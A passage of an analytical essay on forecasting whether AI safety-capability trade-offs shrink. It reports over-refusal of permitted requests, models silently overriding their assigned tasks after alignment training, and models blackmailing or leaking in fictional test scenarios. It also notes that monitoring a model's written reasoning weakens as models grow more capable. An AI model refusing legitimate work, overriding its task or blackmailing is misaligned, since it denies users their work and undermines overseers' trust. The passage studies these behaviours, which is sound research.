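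Over-refusal could follow the same pattern. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 100 requests in a test. Alarming words cause 80 of these refusals, and that number halves with each release. The other 20 refusals are of dual-use requests that the developer can't tell apart from harmful ones, and that number stays the same. The total falls from 100 to 60 with the first release, then to 40, 30, 25 and 22.5. A forecaster who saw only the first release and expected the same 40% drop every time would predict about 8 refusals after five releases, roughly a third of the true number.

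*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* proves a related result for the effort needed to correct a model's faults. If the total effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a curve fitted to small models will underestimate the effort for large ones. Its experiments measured how much computing it took to bring Qwen2.5 models to a fixed safety target, written as

computing needed ∝ N^α

where N is the number of parameters. If α is below 1, correction takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to N. Over the whole range, α was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky stated preferences, such as a wish for power. Correcting larger models was therefore relatively cheaper. But among models with at least 7 billion parameters, α was about 0.6 for both, and estimates of the slope at the very top were around 1, with wide margins. Most of the advantage came from the smaller sizes.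 Part of the result for false answers also reflects how close the largest models already were to the target.

For sycophancy, the only planned run at 72 billion parameters nearly changed the conclusion. It needed far more training examples than expected from the smaller models, which made it look as if the trade-off returned with size. Two further runs fell within the predicted range.

### Conditions under which a cost should shrink

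Knowing what causes a trade-off probably helps more in forecasting it than counting past cases or extrapolating from old scores. Three conditions seem useful, each tied to a different reason why a trade-off might last.

A safety-capability trade-off should shrink if it comes from the model's failure to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. One way to test for this is to ask whether an expert could tell from the request alone that it was harmless. An expert usually could if the only problem is an alarming word, but often couldn't if the request is dual-use.

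A trade-off should also shrink if a model can learn the safe behavior without changing how it does the other task. This seems to be true of mathematics and refusing to help with poisoning, since careful training has left mathematics scores almost intact. Faithfulness to a task may be harder to separate from safety. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied how alignment training leads models to silently override their assigned task. Between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the gap in faithfulness rose from 12.7 to 44.3 percentage points on safety-related material and from 12.5 to 29.9 on capability-related material. The safety gap grew faster in four of the five model families compared, so larger models did not solve this problem.

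Finally, the safeguard must not depend on the model being weak. Reading a model's reasoning works best when the model can't solve hard problems without writing down the steps, and that limitation is disappearing. Some safety scores also depend on weakness. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so a more competent model that complies with as many harmful requests would score worse. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score and was one of the least capable.

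*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that an evaluator might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several benchmarks with preliminary evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or misbehave more. The evidence is unsettled, though. Among 21 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, but among 40 models the correlation was only −0.16.

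These conditions fit the known cases partly because the cases suggested them. A proper test needs cases that haven't happened yet.

### Forecasts that could be checked

There seem to be no published forecasts that give a number and a date for the alignment tax and have since come due. The nearest open question, on the public forecasting site Metaculus, is *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025), about the share of experts who will consider the alignment techniques of the time sufficient. The median forecast was 31%, from only 33 forecasters, and half of the probability lay between 16% and 52%. The question closes in 2030, and experts could call the techniques sufficient or insufficient whatever the size of the alignment tax.

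Forecasts of related quantities have had mixed results. In one competition covering four machine-learning benchmarks, progress on mathematics and academic knowledge beat the forecasts, and only the robustness of CIFAR-10 classifiers fell short. Before adding their last group of models, Wang and colleagues also predicted that the correlation between capability and avoiding misbehavior would be between −0.20 and +0.25, and that its interval would exclude the earlier estimate of −0.44. The new estimate, −0.16, was within the predicted range, but its interval still included −0.44.

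Each rival reading can be turned into a prediction for the end of 2027. The thresholds below are judgment calls, chosen so that the predictions differ.

If these costs are temporary flaws, a generally available Claude model should by then refuse at least 98% of the malicious requests in Anthropic's coding test while helping with at least 99% of the permitted ones. In September 2026, Mythos 5 refused 90.7% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.0% of the permitted ones. For a fair comparison, Anthropic would need to run both models on the same version of the test. Someone who expects a lasting conflict between safety and capability would bet against a model reaching both thresholds, because some malicious requests look just like permitted ones.

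If the conflict between safety and capability is lasting, the public version of Anthropic's best model should still fail at least one in twelve of the scientific and technical tasks that the version for vetted users can solve, which was roughly the loss for Fable 5.1. An optimist should expect a loss smaller than one in fifty. The test would need enough repeated runs to bring the standard error of the difference between the two versions below one percentage point.

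If the measurements are unreliable, many announced reductions should fail to replicate. Researchers could check ten reductions in safety costs that developers announced in 2025 and 2026 by running the older and newer models on a test that no developer has seen. A skeptic should expect at least four of the ten to show less than half the announced reduction, or a loss of safety alongside it, while an optimist should expect at most one. The study wouldn't need developers' private test sets, but it would need access to the older models, so it would have to start before developers retire them.
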